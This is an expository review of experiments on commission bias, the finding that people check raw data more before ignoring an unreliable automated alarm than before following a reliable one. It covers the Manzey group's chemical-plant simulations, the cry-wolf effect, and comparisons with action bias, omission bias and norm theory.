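# Commission bias in the use of automated alarms: why people check before contradicting a cue more than before following it

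## Alarms, raw data and the meaning of commission bias

Commission bias is a proposed tendency of people using automated alarms to accept a small risk of error when they follow the system's cue, but not when they go against it. A basic alarm system monitors a measurement and gives one of two cues in each case. An alarm indicates a problem, while an all-clear signal, which may be a green light or silence, indicates that there is none. Remote smoke detectors and aircraft icing alerts work this way. All such systems can make errors, so a person usually makes the final decision and must judge how far to trust each cue.

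Suppose two operators each work with a system of this kind, but 90% of alarms are correct for the first operator and only 10% for the second. The first can act on every alarm and will intervene needlessly one time in ten. The second can ignore every alarm and will miss a real problem one time in ten. Both rules are effortless and equally accurate. Now suppose both operators can also check the raw data, meaning the underlying information against which a person can test a cue. If people check the raw data because of the risk of error, the two operators should check about equally often.

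In laboratory experiments with students, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found that people acted on most alarms that were correct 90% of the time without checking them. They checked nearly all alarms that were correct only 10% of the time, though they checked less when they had more other work. Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, called this pattern "commission bias" and argued that it holds for automated decision support in general. The pattern alone does not establish a bias, because people might check doubtful alarms for reasons other than a reluctance to contradict a machine.

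### What the numbers measure

Two pairs of numbers describe an alarm system, and it is easy to take one for the other.

The hit rate is the share of real events that set off an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. Both start from the true state of affairs and describe how the device responds to it. An operator has the opposite problem: the alarm is there on the panel and the true state is unknown. What matters then is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of all-clear signals that are correct:

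PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct all-clears / (correct all-clears + misses)

A miss is a real event to which the device does not respond. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events that trigger an alarm, so a rate of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of alarms are false. The percentage of alarms that are false could be almost anything, because it also depends on the base rate, which is how common real events are. With a base rate *b*, a hit rate *H* and a false alarm rate *F*, the positive predictive value, or the share of alarms that are true, is *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

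The device that Manzey and colleagues built for their experiments shows how much the base rate can do. It had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4, and they changed nothing about it except how often real events occurred. Take 100 cases at a base rate of 5%. Five of them are real events, of which the device catches 4 and misses 1. The other 95 are harmless, and the device raises an alarm on 38 of those and correctly passes 57. Then take 100 cases at a base rate of 81%. (The fractions in the table are long-run averages.)

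| Out of 100 cases | Base rate 5% | Base rate 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 4 | 64.8 |
| Misses | 1 | 16.2 |
| False alarms | 38 | 7.6 |
| Correct all-clears | 57 | 11.4 |
| PPV | 4/42 ≈ 0.10 | 64.8/72.4 ≈ 0.90 |
| NPV | 57/58 ≈ 0.98 | 11.4/27.6 ≈ 0.41 |

The same device gives almost worthless alarms where problems are rare and very good ones where they are common. Its all-clear signals are nearly always right in the first setting but wrong more often than not in the second, where someone who had to respond without checking would do better to treat an all-clear as an alarm. An experimenter who raises the PPV by raising the base rate therefore also lowers the NPV, so participants in the two settings differ in more than the quality of their alarms.

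The operator with the 10% alarms has the more typical job of the two. Serious faults are rare in most plants and aircraft, which lowers the PPV, and design choices lower it further. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification*, note that designers usually prefer to fail safe, so they set the alarm threshold to miss little and accept the resulting false alarms. Manzey and colleagues likewise consider PPVs below 0.5 much more common in the field than higher ones. They also think operators probably learn their system's predictive values from experience, at least roughly, but not its hit rate or false alarm rate. This seems right, because an operator who follows up alarms finds out how many were false, whereas working out the hit rate requires a count of all the real events, including those nobody noticed.

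### Follow, ignore or check

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm as if the problem were real, from reliance, which means taking no action because the system has raised no alarm. Joachim Meyer introduced this distinction and argued that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. The best-known failure of compliance is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms respond slowly to new ones or stop responding.

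When raw data don't exist or can't be reached in time, an operator can only follow an alarm or ignore it. When they are available, the operator can also cross-check, which means looking at the raw data before deciding whether to follow the cue. Following the alarm without looking risks an unnecessary intervention, and ignoring it risks a miss. Checking avoids both if the raw data are good, but takes time and attention from other work. Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* describes ignoring and checking as the usual ways operators cope with a system they have stopped trusting: some ignore its alarms, which harms safety, and others check all of them, which reduces productivity.

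Manzey and colleagues assumed that a sensible operator decides in two stages. The operator first judges the alarm by its predictive value alone, following it if that value is high enough and ignoring it if the value is low enough, in both cases without checking the raw data. The operator moves on to the slower second stage, checking the raw data, only when the value falls somewhere in between.

### Why a 10% alarm is as certain as a 90% alarm

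An operator who knows that 90% of alarms are false knows as much about the next case as one who knows that 90% are true. If *p* is the PPV, following an alarm without checking leads to an error with probability 1 − *p*, and ignoring it without checking leads to an error with probability *p*. An operator who chooses the better of these two responses will be wrong 10% of the time at a PPV of 0.9 or 0.1, 30% of the time at 0.7 or 0.3, and 50% of the time at 0.5, where neither response is better than the other. Manzey and colleagues made this point before they had any results, and predicted that checking would follow an inverted U, highest at a PPV of 0.5 and equally low at either end.

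The argument also assumes that the two kinds of error are equally harmful. An operator who follows alarms with a PPV of 0.9 intervenes unnecessarily 10% of the time, while one who ignores alarms with a PPV of 0.1 misses a real problem 10% of the time. Suppose a miss does nine times as much damage as an unnecessary intervention, which is plausible in a chemical plant. If an unnecessary intervention counts as a loss of 1, the operator with the 90% alarms still does best to follow them, at an expected loss of 0.1 per alarm. The operator with the 10% alarms has an expected loss of 0.9 per alarm whether they ignore it (0.1 × 9) or follow it (0.9 × 1). That is nine times the first operator's loss, so we would expect the second operator to check more.

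If people in a real control room checked low-PPV alarms very often, that would therefore not prove they were biased. The asymmetry is puzzling only when both errors carry the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues arranged this by deducting the same number of points for either error, and the points counted towards participants' pay.

### Commission bias and commission errors

Researchers in this field used the word "commission" before anyone wrote of a commission bias, and they meant something else by it. *Automation bias*, a study of airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, defined both errors. In an omission error, someone fails to notice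 a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. For example, a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounded, even though the altimeter is in plain view. In a commission error, someone follows an automated directive or warning without verifying it against other available information, or despite other information that contradicts it. For example, a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an electronic checklist recommended it.

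Commission errors are outcomes that researchers can count case by case. In one of Skitka's studies, students flew simulated flights with a monitoring aid that told them which button to press and when. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On six events the aid gave a directive that these instruments contradicted, and Skitka scored a commission error whenever a student's response matched the directive.

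Commission bias is a difference in behavior between two situations, so counting commission errors doesn't measure it. Someone who follows every 90% alarm and ignores every 10% alarm, never checking either, will follow ten false alarms over 100 alarms of each sort. If contradicting raw data were a click away, those are ten commission errors. But this person shows no commission bias, because they accepted the same risk in both directions. Someone who follows the 90% alarms without checking but checks every 10% alarm does show the bias. This person makes the same ten commission errors on the 90% alarms and none on the 10% alarms, where the raw data reveal every false one.

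People who study automation bias mostly worry about too little checking, whereas the behaviour that needs explaining at a PPV of 0.1 is too much checking. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) again uses the term "automation bias" for both omission and commission errors with imperfect aids. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, have since split it into a weak form, in which people follow a cue without consulting evidence that contradicts it, and a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the cue anyway. Commission bias is closer to the weak form, because it concerns whether people look at the evidence at all, not whether they override what they have seen.

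Researchers do not all use "commission error" in the same way. Wiczorek and Meyer use it for any mistaken reaction to a false alarm, whether or not the person neglected other evidence. By that definition, even someone with no raw data to consult could commit one.

### What counts as contradicting a cue

Nobody directly observed whether participants who checked a cue were about to contradict it. For each cue, the software that Manzey and colleagues used logged whether the participant acted, did nothing or opened the raw data, but not what the participant had been inclined to do beforehand. When an alarm has a PPV of 0.1, ignoring it is better than acting on it without checking, so researchers interpret a check as unwillingness to contradict the alarm without evidence. But a participant who was inclined to act on the alarm might also have checked it, to avoid a pointless intervention.

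There is some support for the usual reading. Participants practised on 100 cases with feedback, then estimated how many alarms of each kind the system produced. Their estimates were mostly fairly accurate, and the experimenters then showed them the true counts. People in the lowest condition therefore had good reason to know that nine alarms in ten were false and that ignoring them was the better choice. However, this knowledge does not quite establish what they intended to do.

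Doing nothing is also ambiguous. In the experiments that offered raw data, participants let a case go by if they didn't respond to the alarm within five seconds, so a deliberate dismissal and a moment's inattention to the screen were logged as the same response.

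## The experiments that found the asymmetry

The asymmetry first appeared clearly in four experiments that Manzey and colleagues ran with 256 students. In each experiment, they randomly assigned every student to one of five groups, and each group worked with alarms of a single PPV (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9). No student worked with both good and bad alarms, so the asymmetry is a difference between groups.

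Earlier research had rarely tested very unreliable alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite a review in which Bliss compared his own studies where participants could check alarms against raw data with those where they couldn't. All-or-nothing responding, which means following or ignoring every alarm, was rare when participants could check (0 to 12%) and much more common when they couldn't (up to 52%). But the PPVs in those studies ranged only from 0.5 to 0.75, which leaves out most of the alarms real operators deal with.

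### One container, step by step

The students played operators in the control room of a chemical plant. Containers of finished product arrived at a control station on the screen, about six a minute, and each stayed for five seconds. An automatic system assessed the molecular weight of the contents and showed a green light for acceptable or a red light for too high. To follow an alarm, the student only had to click a "rework" button and pick "temperature", the only item on a menu. If the student did nothing, the container moved on. A correct decision earned two points, and reworking a good container or letting a bad one through lost two.

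Experiments 2, 3 and 4 also had a "check" button. To see the raw data, a student clicked it, chose the container from a list and waited two seconds for a colored image of the heat distribution inside. The image was always accurate. The student studied it for as long as necessary and then clicked "rework" or "continue". The whole procedure took about eight seconds.

The ordering task, in another part of the screen, was mental arithmetic. The student saw how much of a chemical the plant had and how much it needed, and had 15 seconds to work out the difference, type it in and send the order. A correct order earned 1.5 points. Students could not work on orders while they had a check open, so checking took time away from ordering. The instructions gave both tasks equal priority. Everyone received €7 for taking part, and points could earn them up to €8 more in experiment 1 and up to €15 more in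 the others.

A buzzer had marked every wrong decision during the practice block. It stayed silent once the scored blocks of 100 containers began.

### Without raw data, many people ignored bad alarms

The 56 students in experiment 1 had no check button. Manzey and colleagues expected the group with a PPV of 0.9 to follow every alarm and the group with a PPV of 0.1 to ignore every alarm. They expected most students in the groups between these to use probability matching, which means following about the same share of alarms as are correct, or roughly 30% at a PPV of 0.3.

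The averages looked much like this at the lower end. By the second block, students in the lowest group followed about 16% of their alarms, while those in the two highest groups followed nearly all of them. Few individuals behaved like the average, though. When the researchers sorted students by what each had done in the second block, most had given the same response to at least 90% of alarms. (The split within the three lowest groups follows from the totals and test statistics in the paper.)

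| PPV | Students | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Mixed | Followed at least 90% of alarms | Average share followed by those who mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, an extreme cry-wolf effect. Another 16 followed some alarms and ignored others. The remaining three followed every alarm. One of them was in the group with the lowest PPV and so reworked nine good containers for each bad one.

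Following some alarms and ignoring others lowers a student's score. Without raw data, a student cannot tell a true alarm from a false one, so someone who follows a share *r* of alarms with a PPV of *p* will be right with probability *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*). At a PPV of 0.3, a student who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, while one who follows 30% of them (perfect probability matching) is right only 58% of the time. The students in that group who mixed the two responses followed 47% of alarms on average, which works out to about 51% correct. Manzey and colleagues think these students were hesitant to simply ignore the alarms and chose a compromise. If so, students were somewhat reluctant to dismiss an alarm even when they could not check it.

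The strength of this reluctance seems to depend on the cue. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk used the same simulation but gave students no raw data to check the alarms against. One group had an ordinary red alarm that was right 43% of the time, and they followed 38 of 68 alarms on average. Another group had a four-level system in which a yellow light meant that the molecular weight was "potentially too high". Yellow lights were right 18% of the time, and students acted on 1 in 34 of them. People will evidently disregard a doubtful cue almost every time if its message is tentative and they have no way to check it.

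Wiczorek and Manzey's *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* almost certainly covers the same 56 people as experiment 1. Both publications report 27 women and 29 men with a mean age of 26.98, the same five PPVs and the same payments. The second should therefore not count as a replication, but it does include ratings of trust. Students trusted alarms least at a PPV of 0.5, and their trust rose much more towards 0.9 than towards 0.1. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarms were, which makes sense because an alarm that is wrong nine times in ten is also predictable.

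Students' behaviour correlated with their own estimates of the PPV (0.65), and the researchers found no evidence that trust mediated this relationship. The 0.1 group somewhat overestimated the PPV of its alarms, while the 0.7 and 0.9 groups somewhat underestimated it. These errors make alarms seem more uncertain at both ends of the range, so they don't obviously explain why people would check at only one end.

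### With raw data, only half of the prediction held

In experiment 2, Manzey and colleagues gave the check button to 80 students, 16 to a group. They predicted that checking would follow an inverted U, so students at either end would mostly go back to following or ignoring everything.

Results in the upper half of the range were roughly as predicted. From 0.5 to 0.9, students followed more alarms without checking and checked fewer. At 0.9, following without a check was the most common response, but only four of the 16 students in the first block, and five in the second, followed at least 90% of their alarms unchecked. The others each followed between 23% and 82% of their alarms unchecked and checked the rest.

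Checking rates did not differ significantly among the 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 groups, and only the 0.9 group checked less, so the lower half of the inverted U did not appear. Of the 32 students in the two lowest groups, two ignored more than half their alarms in the second block, and none ignored 90% or more.

The accuracy scores show roughly how high the plateau was. A check always led to the correct decision, so every error came from an alarm that a student followed or ignored unchecked. In the 0.1 group, students decided correctly on 98% of alarms. Ignoring one of these alarms was a mistake only one time in ten, so a 2% error rate means that students ignored at most about 20% of them unchecked, and fewer if they followed any unchecked. They must therefore have checked at least about 80%. The same calculation for the 0.3 group, which was right on 95% of alarms, gives a minimum of about 83%.

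Practice did not reduce this tendency. In experiment 1, the differences between the groups grew from the first block to the second, as students with good alarms followed more of them and students with bad alarms followed fewer. In experiment 2, however, students ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first. By then, those in the lowest group had seen dozens of false alarms, and the researchers had shown them the true figures.

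This happened even though a miss and an unnecessary rework carried the same two-point penalty. Manzey and colleagues offered two possible reasons, a greater fear of misses and a general bias towards following automated cues, but their design could not distinguish between the two.

### Worse alarms, better decisions

The students whose alarms were most often false made the best decisions about them. They were right on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but on only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. Manzey and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical. Most of the difference arose because students with bad alarms checked the raw data more often, and those data were always correct. Students with good alarms accepted a few needless reworks so that they could check less.

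Students in the 0.9 group must also have let some alarms pass without responding, which the paper does not discuss. A student who followed every 90% alarm without opening the raw data would have been right about 90% of the time. The group was right only 87% of the time, even with a fair number of checks, and following alarms too readily cannot produce a score that low. Doing nothing is wrong nine times in ten at this PPV, so the students must have left at least 4% of alarms unanswered, and more once we allow for the checks. Perhaps they were busy with their arithmetic when the five seconds ran out.

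A student in the 0.1 group who was just as distracted would have lost very little, because doing nothing was usually right in that group. The gap between 98% and 87% therefore overstates how much more careful the students with bad alarms were, since some of it arises because a lapse hurts performance much more when most alarms are real.

### Why the cry-wolf effect disappeared

In experiment 1, 12 of the 23 students in the 0.1 and 0.3 groups ignored at least 90% of their alarms, but none of the 32 students in the corresponding groups in experiment 2 did.

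The experiments differed in more than the check button. Students were not randomly assigned to one or the other, and the maximum bonus was almost twice as large in the second. Responses in this simulation also vary considerably between samples. Wiczorek and colleagues note that students followed about 55% of alarms in their study, whereas an earlier study with the same PPV of 0.43, also without raw data, had found 70%. They give no reason for the difference. Still, that kind of variation can hardly explain a drop from 12 of 23 to none of 32.

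A check button would have this effect because, without it, students with bad alarms could only follow or ignore them. Since the penalties were equal, ignoring them was the better choice, and it left more time for orders. The cry-wolf effect in experiment 1 was therefore mostly a sensible policy, although it would be undesirable in a real plant.

The check button lets students take an alarm seriously without acting on it. They can spend eight seconds finding out whether it is false, instead of choosing between a likely error and a possible miss. The students in experiment 1 who hedged by following some alarms more or less at random could have used the button to find out which ones were correct. Anyone uneasy about ignoring a red light can check it instead.

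Students now responded to the alarms, including the few that were real, even though the alarms were no more believable than before. Those in the lowest group still found nothing wrong in about nine checks out of ten, and each of those checks took time from their other work. Raw data have since become a standard remedy in this line of research. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey describe additional information that helps operators validate alarms as a countermeasure to the cry-wolf effect, and then studied how the burden of checking matters.

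### A longer check and a third task

Perhaps an eight-second check was too quick to discourage checking. In experiment 3 by Manzey and colleagues, 60 students had to inspect both temperature and pressure to be sure about a container. Each inspection had its own menu and two-second wait, and a full check now took about 14 seconds. The researchers expected the longer procedure to reduce checking most among students with very bad alarms, who had the least to learn from checking.

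Students checked somewhat less than in experiment 2, but the reduction was small and the researchers found no evidence that it differed between the groups. Checking remained the most common response from 0.1 to 0.7. It fell clearly only at 0.9, where six of the 12 students now followed at least 90% of alarms without checking. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

With 12 students to a group, a moderate shift can easily go undetected in an experiment like this. Students ignored a few more alarms at 0.1 and followed a few more at 0.7, which hints at a shift, but neither trend was significant. Still, the asymmetry seems unlikely to depend on the check being as quick as eight seconds.

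Giving people more to do had a much larger effect than making the check longer. In experiment 4, another 60 students did the ordering and alarm tasks along with a third task, replacing the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed sequence. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. Manzey and colleagues compared the results with those of experiment 2.

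Students now ignored most alarms at a PPV of 0.1, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90% of them. The cry-wolf effect was back, even though the raw data were still available. At 0.7, students followed most alarms directly, which in the previous two experiments had happened only at 0.9. The most common response to an alarm in each group was as follows:

| PPV | Experiment 2 (basic check) | Experiment 3 (longer check) | Experiment 4 (third task) |
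|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 0.3 | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.5 | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.7 | Check | Check | Follow |
| 0.9 | Follow | Follow | Follow |

The last column is nearly symmetrical, and would form the inverted U that the researchers originally predicted if students had checked equally often at 0.3 and 0.7. Ignoring an alarm at 0.3 carries the same 30% risk of error as following one at 0.7, but students checked significantly more at 0.3. On this basis, Manzey and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry appeared in every experiment with raw data, regardless of effort and workload.

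The puzzle began with the contrast between alarms that were correct 10% of the time and alarms that were correct 90% of the time, but in experiment 4 the difference in checking between those two groups was not significant. Busy students in both groups mostly did not check the raw data. There was still some asymmetry, because students were willing to follow alarms unchecked once 70% were correct but did not start ignoring them when 70% were false. This finding rests on one comparison between groups of 12. The asymmetry looks more like a preference that people drop when they are short of time than a fixed refusal to go against an alarm.

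### How many separate studies there are

Almost all of this work comes from one laboratory in Berlin, and some of its publications overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. The "rational consideration" paper is one example. A 2010 book chapter by Gérard and Manzey, *Are false alarms not as bad as supposed after all?*, may be another. Later papers from the same group cite it as showing that access to raw data can weaken the cry-wolf effect, which is also the main practical result of experiment 2. Gérard and Manzey are two of the three researchers behind the 2014 experiments, but the 2014 paper does not mention the chapter. The chapter may describe separate participants or an early version of the same work, so it is safer not to treat it as independent support.

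The four experiments at least used four separate sets of participants. Raw data were available for three of these sets, and the plateau appeared in two of those three. Günzler and Manzey later reported a nearly identical pattern of checking in a different, low-risk task.

### What the simulation left out

Participants did not have to be trained operators, and they all spent well under two hours with the alarms rather than years. The limitations listed in the paper concern the task more than the people. Manzey and colleagues tested a single alarm with two states, and their students had little information besides the odds. An operator in a real control room may have to deal with many connected alarms at once and can often learn something from the context.

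The ease of following an alarm matters most for the asymmetry. In the simulation, acting on an alarm took two or three clicks, while checking it took eight seconds or more. In a real plant, responding to an alarm usually involves much more work, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how often people follow good alarms directly. Such an overestimate would exaggerate the asymmetry, which is the difference between how people treat good and bad alarms. If following a 90% alarm meant half an hour of work, people might well check it first.

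The raw data were also better than most operators can expect, since a single check always showed whether the alarm was correct. Manzey and colleagues leave open how reliable the data must be to have the same effect. An operator whose second instrument is sometimes wrong could check every 10% alarm and still miss a real problem.

The students knew the exact penalty for each error, whereas real operators rarely know the risks so precisely. The researchers suspect that the equal penalties made students in experiment 1 more willing to ignore alarms, especially at middling PPVs, than people would be in a job where ignoring a true alarm could cause an accident.

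## Three explanations and what each predicts

Checking a cue makes sense when the chance of being wrong without a check, multiplied by how bad the error would be, outweighs the effort of checking. Students with 90% alarms and students with 10% alarms faced the same chance of error without a check. If those with 10% alarms checked more, they minded errors more, found checking easier, or misjudged the chances.

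Students might have felt worse about wrongly ignoring an alarm than about wrongly following one, either because ignoring it meant missing a real problem or because it meant going against an automated aid. Or perhaps neither error felt worse, and their checking depended on how long a check took, how many alarms they had to deal with and how little practice they had.

### Fear of a miss

Manzey and colleagues thought students might have seen a miss as riskier than an unnecessary rework despite the equal penalties, and that the cover story about a chemical plant might have encouraged this. This is plausible because the penalty was only two points in a game, and people have learned outside the laboratory that a needless look at the stove does less harm than a fire. A person who sees misses as riskier will check whenever an unchecked decision could end in one, which with alarms means whenever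 they are inclined to ignore an alarm.

The fear would not have to be strong. Suppose a student counts an unnecessary rework as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 2. The expected losses per alarm are then:

| PPV | Ignore without checking | Follow without checking | Loss from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
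| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If checking counts as a loss of 0.15 for this student, they should check at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7 and follow the alarms at 0.9. Those were the most common responses in experiment 2. If a third task raises that loss to 0.4, they should ignore alarms at 0.1, check at 0.3 and 0.5, and follow at 0.7 and 0.9. Those were the most common responses in experiment 4. No loss from checking produces either pattern if both errors count equally, because the losses from ignoring and following are then symmetrical around 0.5. These numbers were chosen to fit known results, so they show only that a modest fear of misses would be enough to produce them.

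A student who counts a miss double looks less plausible in experiment 1, where nobody could check. At a PPV of 0.5, such a student should follow every alarm, because following has half the expected loss of ignoring. Only one of the 12 students at that PPV followed nearly all their alarms, and four ignored nearly all of them. Ignoring alarms left more time for orders, but following one took only two or three clicks.

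Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, put the idea in terms of reliance, starting from a different asymmetry. Several earlier studies had found that misses make people rely less on a system's silence, while false alarms make them both rely less on its silence and comply less with its alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer favour the explanation that reliance is more fragile than compliance over the other possible explanation, that false alarms are more noticeable and do more damage to trust. Relying on an all-clear risks doing nothing while something is wrong, and people who are unsure of their response are unwilling to take that risk. Any doubt about the system, whatever its source, will therefore show up first in how people treat its all-clears.

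On this view, people demand more accuracy from an all-clear than from an alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that a PPV of 0.8 may seem good enough when an NPV of 0.8 already seems too low. They recommend predictive values of at least 0.95 for future experiments that need a system people will treat as neutral. They think their own evidence favours fragile reliance but doesn't settle the matter.

### A bias towards following the aid

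Manzey and colleagues also suggested that the asymmetry might have little to do with danger. People may find an error more tolerable if they made it by complying with an aid than by ignoring one. This might apply to all kinds of decision aids, including car navigation systems. Günzler and Manzey made the strongest version of the claim, that the bias holds whatever the risk and whether or not the system is an alarm.

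A driver who overrules the navigation system and ends up in a traffic jam might feel worse than one who ends up there by obeying it, because the first driver ignored better advice and has nobody else to blame. Checking the traffic map first solves this problem, because the driver is then no longer contradicting the system on a hunch. This would also explain why students whose alarms were right 10% of the time did not follow them all. Even if each error made by following an alarm is easy to bear, they would have made one on nine of every ten alarms.

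For alarms, this account gives the same table of losses as the fear of misses. Ignoring an alarm both risks a miss and contradicts the cue, so both explanations double the same loss. Testing alarms at every PPV from 0 to 1 would not distinguish them. The awkward result from experiment 1 counts equally against both.

Manzey and colleagues compared the proposed bias to "action bias", a tendency to act when doing nothing would be at least as good, and cited a study of penalty kicks in football as an example. They wrote that people may be inclined to "actively respond to the aid in the expected way".

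### Goalkeepers who jump

A penalty kick reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to decide whether to jump left, jump right or stay in the centre at about the same time as the kicker decides where to aim. For *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (2007), Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues searched television archives for penalties in top leagues and championships. Three judges recorded where each ball went and what the goalkeeper did, with left and right defined from the goalkeeper's point of view. The researchers dropped shots that missed the goal and a few on which the judges disagreed, which left 286 kicks.

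| Direction | Share of kicks aimed there | How often goalkeepers chose it | Share of kicks saved when they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 32.2% | 49.3% | 14.2% |
| Centre | 28.7% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| Right | 39.2% | 44.4% | 12.6% |

Goalkeepers saved kicks more than twice as often when they stayed in the centre, yet they almost never did. Bar-Eli and colleagues attribute this to what goalkeepers expect of themselves. Jumping is the norm, so a goalkeeper who jumps the wrong way has tried and been unlucky, while one who stands still and concedes a goal seems to have done nothing.

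They then surveyed 32 of the top professional goalkeepers in Israel. Twenty-five considered jumping more normal than staying in the centre, and seven the reverse. The result was weaker when the goalkeepers rated how bad they would feel about letting in a goal. Fifteen gave the worst possible rating in every case, and two gave the same lower rating throughout. Of the other 15, 11 said they would feel worse after staying in the centre and four after jumping (p = 0.059, one-tailed).

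The advantage of staying is also less certain than it appears from the table, because it is based on only six saves from 18 kicks. Ten of those 18 balls went to the centre, about twice the usual share, so these goalkeepers were either lucky or good at predicting the kick. All six saves were of central balls. If only 28.7% of the balls had gone to the centre, as in the whole sample, the same success rate on central balls would have given them about 17% saves, compared with 13% for goalkeepers who jumped.

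*Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) raises a more basic objection. Kickers choose where to aim partly by what they expect goalkeepers to do, and would shoot at the corners if goalkeepers began to stay put. Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledged this but asked only what was best against the kickers as they then behaved. The 2009 reanalysis treats the penalty as a game between two players, adds 1,043 kicks from the German Bundesliga, and finds goalkeepers on average close to their best strategy. If that is right, jumping is a useful rule of thumb and not a bias, and the penalty study is weak evidence for an action bias in anyone. The same explanation does not apply to the students watching containers, because the containers arrived in random order whatever the students did.

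### Harm by action and harm by inaction

Most research on acting and not acting has found a preference for doing nothing. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, use the term omission bias for the tendency to judge harm by action as worse than equal harm by inaction. They asked 57 students about John, a tennis player who is due to meet a much better opponent in a final and knows that the man is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's house dressing. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in others the opponent orders it himself and John says nothing. John's intention and the opponent's stomach ache are the same in both cases, but 37 students (65%) rated silence as less immoral and only one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or says nothing, 39 students judged silence less harshly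 and none judged it more harshly.

In another experiment, closer to the choice an operator faces, Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to rate two ways of dealing with an infection. Untreated, the infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A procedure that would prevent this had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In half of the cases, the two probabilities were swapped. Most people preferred whichever option was safer, but over all the cases, participants rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. They preferred the more dangerous option in 13% of comparisons when it was doing nothing and in 2% when it was treating. One person who preferred to do nothing explained that after treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

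Researchers dispute how general this bias is. Critics, notably Connolly and Reb, argue that much of the evidence comes from decisions about vaccination, which are unusual in many ways, and that the effect may depend on people comparing the two options side by side. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) tested whether the effect needs that comparison by giving each of 313 people only one version of each story. Participants still judged harm by action more immoral than harm by inaction, by a little under half a standard deviation. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov) varied whether the status quo was good or bad, and found that people always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that did.

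If students had brought this omission bias to the chemical plant task, the asymmetry would have been reversed. Reworking a good container is harm by action, while letting a bad one pass is harm by inaction. The students would therefore have ignored 10% alarms with little checking and checked 90% alarms carefully before acting on them. Anyone who explains the results by action bias has to explain why the usual preference for inaction would reverse when a red light comes on.

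### What counts as normal

Norm theory, which Kahneman and Miller published in 1986, offers such a reason. They argue that people compare what happened with whatever alternatives come easily to mind, and that it is easier to imagine something usual in place of something unusual than the reverse. In one experiment they describe, people read about a man who died when a truck ran a red light and hit his car. In one version he had left work at the regular time but taken an unusual route, and in the other he had taken his regular route but left early. Readers then completed the family's thought "If only...". Of the answers that mentioned the route or the time, over 80% changed whichever had been unusual back to normal.

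Kahneman and Miller, quoted by Spranca and colleagues, suggest that "the affective response to an event is enhanced if its causes are abnormal". Doing nothing is usually normal, so a bad result feels worse after an action. Kahneman and Tversky had asked people about two investors who each ended up $1,200 worse off than they could have been, one because he switched shares and the other because he considered switching and didn't. A large majority thought the one who switched would feel more regret.

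The same reasoning gives the opposite result where action is normal, which is how Bar-Eli and colleagues reconcile their findings on goalkeepers with the literature on omission bias. They cite experiments in which people judged a failure to act more harshly than a harmful act when they expected action. They also give the example of a football coach who leaves the team unchanged after a heavy defeat, which seems odd. The link between unusual behaviour and regret has held up well. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports two preregistered studies with 684 people, who again associated more regret with a bad outcome after exceptional behaviour than after routine behaviour.

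Norm theory predicts commission bias in the use of automated aids if following the cue is normal. An operator who ignores an alarm and misses a fault can easily imagine having followed it. An operator who follows a false alarm finds it harder to imagine having ignored it, because following alarms is the normal response.

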